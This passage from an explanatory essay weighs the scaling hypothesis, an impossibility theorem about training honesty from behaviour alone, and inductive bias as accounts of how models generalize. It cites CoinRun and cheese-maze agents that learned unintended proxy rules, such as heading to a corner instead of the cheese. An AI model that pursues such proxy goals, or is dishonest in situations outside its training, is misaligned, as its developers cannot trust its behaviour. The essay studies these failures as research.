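Lopez-Paz names the scaling hypothesis as the main counterargument. On this view, enough data would contain every correlation in every environment, so a model trained on it would not need a separate principle of invariance, and nobody would have to choose or label environments. A shortcut that often fails in the pooled data stops lowering the average error, as the symptom did when its relation to the disease was reversed in half of the records. The strong benchmark results of well-tuned ERM fit this view but do not establish it, because relying on shortcuts barely lowers the score on many of those benchmarks.

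The "every environment" condition is hard to meet, however. Thirty binary features already have more than a billion combinations, and Lopez-Paz points out that the world keeps producing new situations. A defender of scaling can reply that a model need not see every combination if it learns what each feature does separately. The CoinRun results support this reply, since moving the coin in a small share of levels made the failure much rarer.

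Coverage may not be enough, because the mouse in the cheese mazes still went to the corner after thousands of levels that should have corrected it. More varied data also wouldn't correct feedback that is wrong in unusual cases. The scaling view would be hard to defend if models trained on increasingly varied data kept improving on average while their failure rate in rare situations stopped falling.

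### No certainty from behaviour alone

For any finite set of training situations, some rule, like the one with the yellow pixel, matches the intended behaviour in all of them and differs from it elsewhere. Adding data or environments rules out some of these rules but always leaves others. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem applies this kind of reasoning to honesty. It covers agents that already act optimally by the training objective under every shift, so making an agent more capable would not avoid the problem.

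One might object that certainty is an unreasonable standard, since the same reasoning shows that nobody can be certain the next emerald will be green, or that a bridge that held yesterday will hold today, and people still cross bridges. But engineers trust a bridge because they understand steel and loads, as well as because earlier crossings went well. The comparable knowledge about a network would concern its inductive bias or its internal computation, and training that relies only on behaviour does not supply it.

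Experiments can test whether the theorem's premise of indifference holds in real training, though they can't refute the theorem itself. If ambiguous data led to the intended rule in nearly every run, across many architectures and tasks, the theorem would matter little in practice. In existing experiments, though, agents in CoinRun and the cheese mazes mostly learned the unintended rule.

### Learners that are not indifferent

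Those same failures are evidence that training favours some features over others. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) explains that logic alone never connects data a learner has seen with data it has not, so every successful learner relies on an inductive bias. A network's later behaviour can therefore be predictable even though the training data do not entail it. ERM and EIIL each kept to one feature in both of Lin and colleagues' datasets, and Brown and Young could usually predict which of two objects an agent would reach more often. XRM depends on such a regularity, because it works only if networks tend to learn the same sort of feature first.

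A learner can consistently prefer the wrong feature, as ERM did when it preferred colour although shape was the stable feature. It is also hard to know when a preference will carry over, because the usual justification for an inductive bias is that it has worked before, which is itself an inductive argument. Aaronson illustrates this circularity with people who believe that the future will not resemble the past, and who keep that belief because it has never worked before. The problem also arises in practice, since one group of maze agents favoured colour over shape and another favoured shape over colour.

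Developers can reply that they only need to measure a learner's preferences in conditions close enough to those of use and change those they dislike, which doesn't require solving the riddle of induction. The experiment with documents about cheese shows that this is possible, since different documents led models to draw different values from the same chats. Of the four views, this one best accounts for both the successes and the failures, but so far it supports predictions mainly in settings close to those already studied.

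It would be much weaker if preferences measured in small models failed to predict those of larger ones, or if repeated runs of the same training recipe behaved in unrelated ways in new situations. There is already some evidence for the second possibility. D'Amour and colleagues found that copies of one image classifier were about equally accurate on objects in unusual settings but often disagreed about individual pictures. An inductive bias can evidently determine how often a model is right without determining what it does in a particular case.
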